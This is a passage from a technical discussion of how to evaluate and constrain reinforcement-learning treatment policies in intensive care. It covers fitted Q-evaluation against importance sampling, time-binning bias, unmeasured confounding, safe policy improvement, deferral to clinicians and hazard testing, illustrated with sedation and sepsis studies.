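Fitted Q-evaluation always produces an estimate for the 200 complex stays. If the policy and the clinicians agree in 90% of the 4,800 hours, the model must predict the effect of a dose the patient did not get for 480 hours, and at 50% agreement this rises to 2,400. The output doesn't show which case applies. The model is also trained to reduce its average error, and these patients contribute little to that average. If they make up 200 of 10,000 stays and Q overstates their survival by 10 percentage points, this adds only 0.2 points to the overall estimate.

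Researchers should estimate the policy's value with a separate fit rather than read it from the model that trained the policy. The policy picks the doses with the highest predictions from that model, including predictions that are too high by chance. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that values read from the training model were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

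A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two methods. It starts with the model's prediction and corrects it using the model's weighted errors on patients who received the recommended dose. In large samples, it gives the right answer if either the model or the estimated behaviour policy is correct. But the correction relies on the same weights, so in 200 complex stays it may depend on five patients, and without them the estimate is just the model's prediction.

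### A dexmedetomidine policy on which the two methods disagreed

Lee and colleagues applied both methods to their policy for preventing delirium with dexmedetomidine. They developed it on 2,531 ICU admissions in Seoul and tested it on 274 in Salzburg. The reward was +1 at the end of a stay without delirium and −1 for delirium. The table gives the estimated values with 95% confidence intervals.

| Patients | Method | Clinicians | Learned policy | Effective sample size |
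|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Fitted Q-evaluation | −0.051 (−0.077 to −0.025) | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) | – |
| Seoul | Weighted importance sampling | 0.283 (0.249 to 0.313) | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | 3.33 of 2,531 |
| Salzburg | Fitted Q-evaluation | −0.436 (−0.474 to −0.402) | 0.186 (0.139 to 0.236) | – |
| Salzburg | Weighted importance sampling | −0.251 (−0.355 to −0.139) | 0.923 (0.005 to 2.667) | 8.00 of 274 |

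In the Seoul study, the policy performed much better than clinicians when estimated by fitted Q-evaluation, but much worse when estimated by importance sampling. The abstract reports only the fitted Q-evaluation results, though it also states that the policy needs further off-policy evaluation.

The importance sampling result is too imprecise to show that the policy is harmful. The effective sample is 3.33 admissions, and the interval runs from far below the clinicians' value to far above it. Lee and colleagues had already softened the policy to keep the weights from falling to zero, giving the recommended dose a probability of 0.99 and spreading the remaining 0.01 over the other doses. With 15 dose levels, each mismatch still cuts an admission's weight about 1,400-fold relative to a match. The average admission had 17 six-hour steps, and the policy recommended roughly half the dose that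 clinicians gave.

One of the five Seoul test groups has an estimate of 1.086, which is impossible for a weighted average over whole stays because no stay can earn more than 1. The researchers presumably reweighted each time step separately and added up the results, which can produce estimates outside the possible range.

The fitted Q-evaluation result looks much firmer, but the clinicians' column provides a check. Clinicians treated these patients, so the value of their care is the average recorded reward, with no reweighting needed. Of the 2,531 admissions, 1,721 had no delirium and 810 did, which gives an average of about 0.36 if an admission scores +1 without delirium and −1 with it, and somewhat less after discounting. The importance sampling figure of 0.283 is consistent with that. The fitted Q-evaluation figure of −0.051 is 0.33 lower, an error that is large compared with the 0.44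 advantage the method found for the learned policy.

The results for the five test groups are worse. Importance sampling estimated the clinicians' value at between 0.270 and 0.292 in all five. Fitted Q-evaluation gave estimates from −0.570 to 0.436, each with an interval of only about ±0.05, so the intervals evidently leave out most of the model's error. In three of the five groups, fitted Q-evaluation gave random dosing a higher value than the clinicians' treatment. The learned policy may still be better than usual care, but fitted Q-evaluation cannot establish that.

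Lee and colleagues count the Salzburg results as a strength, since both methods favoured the policy there and the intervals did not overlap. These results are some evidence for the policy because they come from a different hospital and country, but the importance sampling result rests on the equivalent of eight patients. The Salzburg records also lacked three of the policy's 35 inputs and had no delirium assessments, so the researchers counted a patient as delirious if staff gave an antipsychotic or clonidine. Clonidine is also a sedative, so some of those patients may only have been switching sedatives. The researchers conclude that the effective sample sizes are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty.

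Agreement between methods is useful mainly when they can fail independently. *EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates sepsis treatment both by importance sampling and in simulated patients. It argues that consistent results are stronger evidence than either method alone, because importance sampling has high variance when a policy diverges from clinicians, while simulation depends on the accuracy of the simulator. This is right about statistical error, but researchers usually build the simulator from the same records, so if those records are misleading, both methods can be wrong in the same direction.

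### How grouping the records by time distorts the evidence

Both methods assume that the state came before the dose and the outcome after it. Hospital records arrive at irregular times, and researchers usually group them into fixed time bins before training. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had resampled their data this way. Only three of the 50 had tested a policy prospectively in people, and 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

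Suppose the woman becomes agitated at 2.10 p.m. and her nurse raises the propofol at 2.24. With hourly bins, the researcher has to decide which hour's measurements to treat as the reason for the dose. If the state uses measurements from the same hour as the dose, it can include readings taken after the change, so the program chooses the dose using data that already reflect some of its effects. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. The recommended remedy is to use measurements from the preceding hour. But then the record shows the nurse raising propofol in a patient who was calm between 1 and 2 p.m., and the agitation that prompted the change appears to result from it.

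To measure how often binning reverses the apparent order of events, Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 ICU patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which a high glucose reading preceded an insulin increase and 2,049 in which a low reading preceded a reduction or stop. The median delay was 14 minutes for the increases and 8 for the reductions. Binning reversed the order in over 70% of these pairs, and wider bins reversed more of them. The overall rate is roughly what one would expect, because with a 14-minute delay and hourly bins, both events land in the same bin if the first happens in the first 46 minutes of the hour, which is 77% of the time. Averaging within bins also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

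Frost and colleagues then tested the effects of resampling in a diabetes simulator that American regulators accept in place of animal studies. A trained program acted as a competent clinician who made decisions at irregular intervals. The researchers trained policies on its records, either unprocessed or resampled, and then had the policies treat simulated patients. The policies trained on four-hour bins all did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the unprocessed records.

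Because the simulator can measure a policy's true return, it also allows a rare direct test of fitted Q-evaluation. The estimates were reasonably accurate on the unprocessed records. But on binned records, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the baseline for policies that actually matched it or did worse. Training and evaluation used the same distorted records, so exploiting the distortion raised a policy's estimated return.

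The size of the effect may not carry over to sedation. The simulated clinician acted at random intervals, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates, and the simulated patients had far fewer measurements than an ICU patient. Glucose also responds to insulin faster than delirium responds to any treatment. Still, Lee and colleagues used six-hour bins, wider than any that Frost and colleagues tested, and a nurse may change propofol several times in an hour. A developer can easily repeat the first part of the study with the unit's own data by counting how many pairs of agitation and dose change fall into the same bin.

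Merging different patients into one category causes a related problem that more data cannot fix. Suppose half of a group of patients have weak hearts, but the research database does not record which half. Clinicians gave high and low doses of propofol equally often in both halves, and 20% of patients died on either dose. A policy that can detect weak hearts would give those patients the low dose and everyone else the high dose. Its death rate could be 0%, if patients never die on the dose it would give them and 40% die on the other dose, or 40%, if the reverse is true. In both cases, the records would show the same 20% death rate for each dose.

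*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves that, for a single decision, researchers can determine a policy's value exactly, whatever the outcomes, only if all patients grouped under one record have the same importance weight for each treatment. The example does not meet this condition, because a patient on the high dose has a weight of 2 with a strong heart and 0 with a weak one. A database can therefore discard much detail without harm if it keeps the distinctions on which the policy or the clinicians acted. For rare, complex patients, those distinctions are often the first to be lost, because an uncommon diagnosis is recorded as "other" or absorbed into a comorbidity index.

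### What the records leave out

Even large studies with careful timing cannot rule out *unmeasured confounding*, or confounding by something missing from the records. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how researchers deal with it. The team learned a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second drug to raise blood pressure, in septic patients already on norepinephrine. They developed the rule on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 628 more from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals across the United States.

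The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of the external patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%, and it recommended starting vasopressin at lower doses of norepinephrine than clinicians did. Under weighted importance sampling, the rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52), although the interval in the internal test set ran from −48 to 129. In a separate analysis, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

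The 31 points are hard to interpret. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses this study as an example, the reward subtracts 20 for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, and nobody has calibrated these weights against evidence. About 41% of the external patients died, so preventing every death would add only about 8 points on that scale. The reported gain for the mortality component alone is 29, so the published differences must use another scale, and readers cannot convert them into lives saved. The main article also gives no effective sample size. Among patients who received vasopressin from clinicians and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% started it in the hour the rule recommended.

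The mortality analysis is easier to interpret, and Kalimouttou and colleagues tested it in several ways. One was the *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain an association away. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An odds ratio of 0.81 for a common outcome corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted. The formula then gives the reported figure of 1.46. So a hidden factor could account for the whole result if it made survival and treatment in line with the rule each 1.46 times as likely. By the same calculation, a hidden factor that made each about 1.27 times as likely would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

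That threshold is not hard to reach in septic shock. When doctors and a family have agreed not to escalate treatment, the doctors often withhold a second vasopressor, and the patient will probably die. The article does not list such decisions among its variables. Because the rule recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone, these deaths would be counted among patients whose clinicians disagreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that the models also omitted the source of the infection and how soon it was treated with surgery or antibiotics.

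They also ran falsification tests, which look for effects that should not exist. For example, matching the rule should not affect whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered time block. They found no significant association, but the estimated odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. This estimate is almost as far above 1 as the main result is below it, so the test was too imprecise to detect a bias large enough to matter. The association with mortality lost significance with two-hour bins, with equal reward weights and with a discount factor of 0.95. Adding hospital-level variables in the largest data set gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval that just included 1.

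The rule may still be right. The result held across independent hospital systems, three simple rules for starting vasopressin did worse in the same analysis, and there is a plausible biological reason to start the drug early. These findings are a good argument for a randomised trial, which the study says the rule needs before it is used at the bedside. The study evaluated one yes-or-no decision an hour in more than 10,000 external patients. Evidence for a sedation policy that sets four continuous doses will be much weaker if it comes from 200 complex patients.

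A large E-value is not enough reason to trust an estimated improvement. Rhee's study of 44,894 stroke patients found an apparent improvement of 0.0101 over doctors' choices (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37. The reward depended on patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome from information available before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The improvement shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.291). The same adjustment to one-year outcomes removed an apparent improvement of 0.0133.

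Subtracting a patient's expected outcome at admission shouldn't change the difference between two policies, because both start with the same patients. The estimate from fitted Q-evaluation did change, which suggests that it had included some of the patients' prognosis in the effect of treatment. The test is imperfect, however, because the adjusted reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery, and Rhee estimates that the subtraction could remove about a quarter of a genuine treatment effect.

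Rhee concludes that E-values miss this kind of bias because it enters through the reward. Rhee's calculation of the E-value is at least as important a cause. It divides the improvement by its standard error before converting it to a risk ratio, so a tiny effect in a very large sample becomes a large ratio. An E-value of 18.37 implies a risk ratio of about 9.4, which does not reflect the size of the improvement, a hundredth of a point.

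For policies that make many decisions, a more direct sensitivity analysis calculates bounds on how much the estimated value could change if hidden factors had altered the clinicians' treatment probabilities by a stated amount. These bounds widen quickly as the number of decisions grows. If a hidden factor could shift the probability of each hourly dose by 10%, the weight given to a 24-hour stay could be wrong by a factor of about ten. Even wide bounds are informative because they show how much of the estimate's apparent precision came from assuming that the records included every relevant factor.

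When outcomes are missing, developers can still test whether the policy responds sensibly to changes in a patient. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that fitted Q-evaluation and measures of imitation cannot detect whether a policy respects clinical principles. It proposes three audits that change a patient's recorded physiology in a controlled way and compare the policy's response with sepsis guidelines. For sedation, a developer could lower the woman's mean pressure from 66 to 56 in the input, change nothing else, and see whether the recommended propofol falls. The test needs no matching patients, so it works for rare cases. But it can only catch violations of principles that someone has already written down, and it doesn't estimate whether patients would do better.

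### What to report for a rare subgroup

Researchers evaluating the 200 complex stays should define the subgroup before seeing any results and begin their report with that definition. They should then give the number of patients, stays and deaths, since one patient may have several stays. They should also report in how many hours the policy departed from clinicians, and in how many of those hours the records contain similar patients who received close to the recommended dose.

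Researchers need to calculate the effective sample size for the subgroup itself, because an overall figure of 500 could include three complex patients. They should also report the average weight, the largest weight's share of the total, how they grouped doses, and any softening of the policy. The last two can greatly change the effective sample size.

Researchers should name the main method in advance and report both estimates with their intervals, even when they conflict. They should also report the fitted Q-evaluation estimate for the clinicians' own care next to the recorded average. This comparison takes little extra work, and a large gap is a reason to distrust the estimate for the learned policy. Simple policies provide another check. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025), a thesis on policies for sepsis and insulin, uses naive baselines to choose between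 estimators and recommends evaluating policies separately in different groups of patients. An estimator that favours random sedation, or no sedation at all, in complex patients is unreliable, regardless of its estimate for the learned policy.

Researchers should repeat the analysis with different time bins, reward weights and models of the behaviour policy, and report every version. They should name the most likely unmeasured confounders for this subgroup, such as decisions to limit treatment, and say how strong each would have to be to reverse the result. They should also estimate specific harms separately, because a policy can earn a higher reward while causing more hours of low blood pressure. If no such harm appears in a small subgroup, the number of patients limits how low a rate they can claim.

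The developers should also decide beforehand the minimum effective sample size for estimating the policy's value. Below that minimum, they should report "no estimate" and the counts that explain why. If they reported a number such as 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) instead, people could easily quote it, and it would be hard to retract. Without an estimate, the developers still have to decide whether the policy may depart from clinicians in these patients at all.

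## Limiting where the policy may depart from clinicians

Developers who cannot estimate how a policy would perform in complex patients can still limit how far it departs from clinicians' doses. They can build the limit into training, for example by penalising unusual doses, or apply it afterwards by blocking or withholding some recommendations. Nearly all these methods keep the policy close to what the records contain, and most work less well when the patient is unusual.

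### A penalty averaged over all patients

Romero-Hernández and Camara trained their sedation policies with *behaviour regularisation*, a penalty for doses that differ from those clinicians gave. Training minimises the average, over all recorded hours, of

−λ × Q(state, policy's dose) + (policy's dose − clinician's dose)²

Q is the predicted total reward, and λ rescales it so that its average size is 2. The squared difference is a sum over the four drug groups.

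Suppose a drug's dose runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty is the squared difference between the policy's dose and the clinicians'. A policy that differs by 0.05 every hour has an average penalty of 0.0025. A policy that matches clinicians in 99% of hours and differs by 0.5 in the other 1% has the same average penalty. If that 1% consists of the most complex patients, the penalty does little to protect them from large departures.

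The penalty also doesn't cap how far the policy can depart from clinicians. A dose that raises the predicted reward by an eighth of the reward's average size gains 0.25 in the formula, enough to offset the penalty for a departure of 0.5. Predictions are least reliable in rare patients, so some of these predicted gains will be errors. Developers could give the penalty more weight, but the same weight applies to every patient, so this would also suppress well-supported improvements in common cases.

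Squaring the difference causes another problem when clinicians disagree. If half of them give a certain kind of patient no propofol and half give 0.6, the penalty is smallest at 0.3, a dose none of them chose.

In the sedation study, the penalty kept average agreement high, but the learned policy still differed more from the clinicians' policy as comorbidity rose. The penalty provides no guarantee for any individual patient.

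### Changing only what the records cover well

*Safe policy improvement* is the search for a policy that, with high probability, does no worse than the existing one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed that if the records contain fewer than a set number of examples of an action in a given state, the new policy must copy the clinicians' probability of choosing that action. Among the actions with enough examples, the policy gives all the remaining probability to the one with the highest estimated value.

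The table applies the rule to two invented patient states, with a threshold of 50 examples. Raising fentanyl has the best estimated value in both.

| Choice for the next hour | Common state: examples | Clinicians | New policy | Rare state: examples | Clinicians | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise propofol | 400 | 40% | 0% | 16 | 40% | 40% |
| Raise fentanyl | 300 | 30% | 98% | 12 | 30% | 30% |
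| Change nothing | 280 | 28% | 0% | 10 | 25% | 25% |
| Start dexmedetomidine | 20 | 2% | 2% | 2 | 5% | 5% |

In the common state, the policy gives fentanyl the combined probability of all three well-recorded choices. Dexmedetomidine keeps its 2%, however good or bad it looks, because 20 examples are too few. In the rare state, no choice reaches the threshold, so the policy copies the clinicians. The policy can change the probabilities only when at least two choices reach the threshold, because a single one would just keep its own probability.

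A screen that displayed only the most probable choice would break this rule. It would always recommend more propofol in the rare state, even though clinicians chose that 40% of the time. The system should show no recommendation in that state.

Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 5 × 5 grid, training policies on 100,000 randomly generated datasets. Ordinary reinforcement learning fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. With bootstrapping, even the worst 1% of policies did about as well as the existing policy or better, apart from slight losses on the smallest datasets.

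The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. On the grid, the existing policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The paper's formula requires about 8 million examples of every action in every state to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss of no more than 0.1. The experiments used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20 examples. Hospitals that adopt a threshold of 50 would therefore be relying on simulation results, with almost no assurance from the theorem.

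The proof also assumes that the existing policy's probabilities are known, but researchers have to estimate clinicians' probabilities. In the rare state, the 5% for dexmedetomidine comes from 2 examples in 40, so the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) provides guarantees for this situation and found that bootstrapping from estimates usually performed about as well as bootstrapping from the true baseline. But *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) found that the worst results on a simulated grid deteriorated when estimates replaced the true probabilities.

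Two variants relax the rule. The first lets the policy reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action but not increase it. Laroche and colleagues found that it usually did better than the strict version, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) points out that it has no safety guarantee. In medicine, 20 bad outcomes could lead it to remove a treatment that clinicians had reserved for a few patients who needed it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes the second variant, which replaces the sharp threshold with graded limits, and reports better safety and average performance in simulation.

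All these counts depend on which patients the developer treats as similar. The inputs to Romero-Hernández and Camara's program include no diagnoses. If a developer counted cases using only those inputs, the woman with heart failure could appear to have hundreds of similar patients, most of them with healthy hearts. A narrower definition of similarity would exclude the patients with healthy hearts but leave too few examples to reach any useful threshold.

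### Keeping the whole course of treatment within the records

A policy can choose a familiar dose every hour and still lead a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. Researchers call a combination of state and dose *out of distribution* if it lies outside the region the records cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a "guardian" built to keep both states and doses inside that region.

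The guardian is a classifier that marks each combination as inside or outside the region. The researchers also trained a model of how patients respond to treatment and used it to simulate patients under each candidate policy. They then searched for the policy with the highest reward among those whose simulated patients rarely left the region.

The constraint is an average over all starting patients, so a policy can meet it even if it often leaves the region for a small group. Suppose the limit lets 5% of simulated stays leave the region, and complex patients account for 2% of stays. Every one of their stays could leave the region and the policy could still meet the limit. Developers could avoid this by setting a separate limit for complex patients, though they would need enough of these patients to train the policy and check that it meets that limit.

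Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that meets the constraint stays inside the region for a chosen number of steps. The printed condition on the amount of data looks wrong. With 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01 between the theorem's two coverage settings, it requires only 13 records to map a space of 13 patient measurements and two drug doses. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result here, squares the margin rather than the number of records and would require about 15,000. The experiments also used a different classifier from the one in the proof.

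They tested the method on 18,923 ICU stays with sepsis. Without the guardian, the policies trained in the simulated patients almost never agreed with clinicians. With it, the main policy reached 55% agreement. Its estimated mortality was 1.4%, against 6.3% for clinicians, which is 78% lower. Very few sepsis treatments have reduced mortality in large trials, so most of that difference is probably error in the estimate. The rise in agreement is better evidence that the guardian works as intended, stopping the policy from exploiting parts of the simulation where there are no data.

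*Pessimistic value estimates* serve the same purpose by lowering the predicted reward wherever data are scarce. Romero-Hernández and Camara used a mild form, training two networks to predict the reward and using the lower prediction in the training targets. But both networks learned from the same records, so they can make the same mistake about a rare patient.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) measures scarcity directly, as the average distance from each recorded combination of state and dose to the ten nearest others. The 30% with the shortest average distances incur no penalty. The other 70% lose reward in proportion to how isolated they are, with a steeper rate for the most isolated.

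In sepsis records, pessimism raised agreement with clinicians in the last few steps of each stay from 75% to 86%, the figure given in the abstract. But agreement over the whole stay fell from 69% to 64%, and the doses of both vasopressors and fluids moved slightly further from the clinicians'. These results show that pessimism can't substitute for a limit on deviation. They don't contradict the method's purpose, because a policy can use only well-recorded doses and still depart from clinicians.

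Pessimism is less useful in rare cases. If the woman's heart and kidneys make her unlike everyone else in the records, her nearest neighbours are far away whatever dose she receives, so the penalty is about the same for every dose and does little to help choose between them. The penalty mainly discourages treatments that lead to rare states, which doesn't help a patient who is already in one when she arrives. Sharma and colleagues add that it can penalise a good, frequently used treatment because patients who receive it recover along many different paths, each of them uncommon.

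Wanjari justifies the penalty by assuming that the true value cannot change too quickly with distance. This assumption is risky for propofol at a mean pressure of 66 mmHg.

### Limits on the dose and on each change

Developers can also restrict the recommendations themselves. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) did this for ventilator settings in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, using data from 1,118 ICU admissions for covid-19 in the Netherlands. Their policies chose the oxygen concentration and PEEP, the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. Each setting had a few levels, and the restricted policies could change one or both settings by only one level at a time.

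The researchers trained 69,120 models and evaluated a restricted and an unrestricted policy from each, 138,240 in all. Of these, 17,182 (12%) performed well when the researchers estimated their value from past records. They then used *cross off-policy evaluation*, which tests whether a policy still performs well under a different reward. They had trained each model with one of six balances between short-term gas exchange and final outcomes such as death, and now evaluated each policy under the other five. Of the 17,182 policies, 9,635 (56%) passed.

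This is a good test of whether a policy depends on one arbitrary choice of reward weights, and 44% of the apparently good policies failed it. It doesn't test whether the records are misleading, because every evaluation used the same patients. Some policies would also pass by luck, since there were 138,240 to choose from and only about 335 admissions set aside for testing. When the researchers inspected one of the best-scoring models, they found it was biased against combining high PEEP with 80–100% oxygen, a setting used mostly for patients with very sick lungs. The published pass rates combine restricted and unrestricted policies, so they don't show how much safety the restriction added.

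Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that their restriction can block a better action, such as a large increase in support for a patient who suddenly deteriorates. A limit on each change also still allows large changes over time. If a policy may raise propofol by 0.5 mg/kg/h at each hourly step, it can raise the dose from 1 to 4 mg/kg/h in six hours, so the policy also needs a maximum dose.

For sedation, the limits should depend on the drug and on whether the dose is being raised or lowered. If the woman's blood pressure falls to 55, the system should be able to recommend stopping the propofol at once. But abruptly stopping an opioid or a benzodiazepine after a week can cause withdrawal, so those drugs also need a limit on reductions. Clinicians would have to set these limits. A maximum dose that is safe for most patients may be too high for the woman and too low for someone who has used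 opioids for years.

*Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much such limits can reduce a policy's estimated benefit. The study capped norepinephrine at 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute and limited each change to either 0.1 or 0.2. The policy with the looser limit had almost four times the estimated gain over clinicians (0.511 against 0.136 per step), but it agreed with them less often on norepinephrine (12% against 18%). That policy also had no penalty for unfamiliar doses, so these differences can't be attributed to the limit alone.

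The same policies chose whether to give vasopressin, and nothing limited that choice. Clinicians gave it 39% of the time, whereas the policy with the looser norepinephrine limit recommended it 97% of the time. A sedation policy with a strict limit on propofol might likewise recommend opioids more often, so developers need to examine the limits on all four drug groups together.

Hard limits are especially useful for rare patients because they don't depend on having similar patients in the records. If the software works correctly, a maximum dose applies to every patient every hour, but it guarantees only that the recommendation stays below the maximum. Penalising hazardous actions in the reward discourages them but doesn't rule them out.

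### Offering several options

A system can show all the doses that seem about equally good instead of recommending just one. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) develops *set-valued policies*, which include every action whose estimated total reward is close to the best. The clinician chooses among these actions using information the program doesn't have, such as side effects or what the patient wants. The paper gives guarantees on how close to optimal these policies are, and reports meaningful groups of near-equivalent treatments in simulations and in a real clinical task.

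For the woman at 2 p.m., the set might contain a little more fentanyl or a low dose of dexmedetomidine. Her nurse, who knows she was grimacing before anyone changed the propofol dose, could choose the fentanyl. Offering these options uses the nurse's knowledge better than giving a single recommendation to accept or refuse.

But similar predictions can mean either that the treatments are equivalent or that the model has too little data to distinguish them. Suppose the model predicts −1.48 for fentanyl, −1.50 for dexmedetomidine and −1.90 for changing nothing, and each prediction could be wrong by 0.5. The set would then leave out the option of changing nothing, which might be the best choice. One remedy is to keep every option that could still be best given the data. For a rare patient this might be all of them, and the system should then report that it has no useful advice.

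### Deferral and what has to follow it

*Deferral* means that the policy gives no recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Sharma and colleagues' method defers unless the records contain at least a set number of similar cases and the action it would recommend had an average outcome at least as good as the overall average for those patients.

They tested it on ICU patients with low blood pressure, requiring 50 similar cases. The policy deferred more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method they tried with a higher estimated value than the clinicians'. They argue that doctors can review such a policy much faster because it makes so few recommendations.

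The method's guarantee is tighter than the one for bootstrapping but still too loose to use here. With 50 examples per action, 100 well-recorded combinations of state and action, 95% confidence and a discount factor of 0.99, the simpler version of the bound allows a loss 39 times the highest possible value.

Deferral would probably be even more common in complex patients. The 200 complex stays discussed earlier contain 4,800 hours. If a developer sorts them into 20 kinds of patient state and five levels of propofol, each combination has 48 hours on average, just below the threshold. With five levels for each of the four drug groups, there are 625 dose combinations per state, and the average falls to 0.4 hours. The combinations with many more examples will be clinicians' usual choices rather than the departures the policy is meant to offer.

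Counting hours also exaggerates the evidence, because 50 similar hours could come from two patients. Sharma and colleagues counted each patient's stay only once in their proof but included every similar hour in practice. Counting patients makes more sense for a safety threshold.

The timing of a deferral matters as well as its frequency. If a system waits until the woman's blood pressure has collapsed, her nurse takes over with fewer options. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares the expected result of deferring now with that of waiting until the next step, so the system can hand over early. The comparison relies on a model of how the patient will change, and that model is again weakest in rare cases.

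Developers can also train a system to defer when the clinician is likely to do well. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) did this for antibiotic prescriptions. Once the algorithm deferred in more than 40% of cases, its advantage over doctors in the remaining cases grew as it deferred more often. This approach works well for antibiotics because laboratory tests can show whether a drug the patient never received would have worked. No such test exists for a dose of propofol, so developers of a sedation policy cannot reliably learn where clinicians go wrong.

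Before using the system, a hospital must decide what happens after a deferral. In decision support, the screen should show that there is no recommendation and why, such as too few similar patients or a missing blood pressure reading. It should also remove the previous recommendation. If the 1 p.m. dose is still on the screen at 2 p.m., the woman's nurse could easily take it as advice to change nothing. After a deferral, the nurse follows the unit's usual sedation protocol and calls a doctor if the protocol doesn't cover the situation.

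Deferring is harder in a closed loop because the pump is already running. If the system defers because the woman's pressure has dropped to 58, keeping the propofol at the same rate continues the treatment that may be causing the drop, but stopping it could leave her awake and pulling at her breathing tube. The team needs a fallback for each drug and situation, an alarm that continues until someone takes over, and a rule for when the system may resume. It also needs enough staff for hours when several patients need a decision.

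The hospital should record each deferral with its reason, the dose that staff chose and what happened to the patient. It should also report the deferral rate separately for complex patients, because a system that defers in 20% of all cases could still almost never advise on the complex patients the hospital bought it for.

### How strict the limits should be

Strict limits remove most departures whose effects nobody can estimate, which matters most for patients with little reserve, such as the woman. But they also remove the improvements that developers built the policy to make. Romero-Hernández and Camara's policy B differed from clinicians mainly in patients with many illnesses, so a strict threshold would remove much of the difference between the policy and usual care.

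Yan and colleagues' results show this trade-off. When they added the guardian to a standard pessimistic method, agreement with clinicians rose from 79% to 91%, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.9% to 5.5%. The records cannot show whether the guardian blocked treatments that would have saved lives or removed benefits that existed only in the model.

Usual care also carries risks, so deferring to clinicians is only as safe as their decisions in that situation. If limits always return complex patients to usual care, the hospital will never learn whether the policy could have treated them better.

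Even so, the limits should start out strict for complex patients, because thresholds that seem demanding still allow a lot of error. If 50 patients received each of two doses and about 30% of them died, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality would extend about 18 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 5 points either way would take about 650 patients on each dose. Sharma and colleagues' rule requires only that the recommended action's average outcome was no worse than the overall average, so a dose that made no difference would pass about half the time. Developers can loosen the limits for a group once studies in patients provide better evidence than the records do.

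A dose can also be common in the data and still be harmful. Clinicians have sedated many patients deeply in their first days on a ventilator, so deep sedation would pass any count-based test, even though evidence links it to higher mortality. Having more examples of a dose also doesn't remove confounding from estimates of its effect.

For this reason, Yan and colleagues added safety limits that don't depend on what clinicians usually did. Their policy had to keep simulated patients' blood oxygen saturation at 92% or above and urine output at 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour or more. These limits also applied to averages over simulated patients, so a policy could meet them while a few patients fell well below. An equivalent limit for sedation might cover mean arterial pressure and breathing rate, and developers would have to check it separately in complex patients.

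## Testing hazards and rare cases before patients are exposed

A hazard test puts a policy in a situation that clinicians know to be dangerous and checks whether its recommendation would make matters worse. If the woman with heart failure has a mean arterial pressure of 56, an intensive care doctor can tell, without estimating her chance of survival on each dose, that she should not get more propofol. Hazard tests therefore work even when nobody can estimate how a patient would fare under the policy. But they cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, and the records may contain too few examples of a rare danger to test the policy on it properly.

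### Turning a hazard into a test

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for hazards using a method adapted from the chemical industry. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through the steps of treatment and asked what would happen if someone skipped a step or did it unnecessarily, late or wrongly. For vasopressors, they identified six hazards, including giving no drug, giving the wrong dose and changing the dose suddenly.

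They then traced each hazard back to its possible causes. The sudden change had 19 possible causes, only five of which were in the policy's design and training. Testing the policy alone does not address the other 14, which include a kinked line, a nurse miscalculating a dose, someone entering another patient's data, and a doctor accepting a bad recommendation because it came from a computer.

A test needs a clinical situation, an action that the policy must not recommend in that situation, a numerical threshold for each, and a criterion for passing. For the woman, the situation might be a mean arterial pressure below 60 mmHg, and the forbidden action might be raising propofol by more than 0.25 mg/kg/h. The policy might pass if it recommends no such rise in 3,000 cases. Developers should set all these numbers before running the test, because a small change in one can turn a failure into a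 pass.

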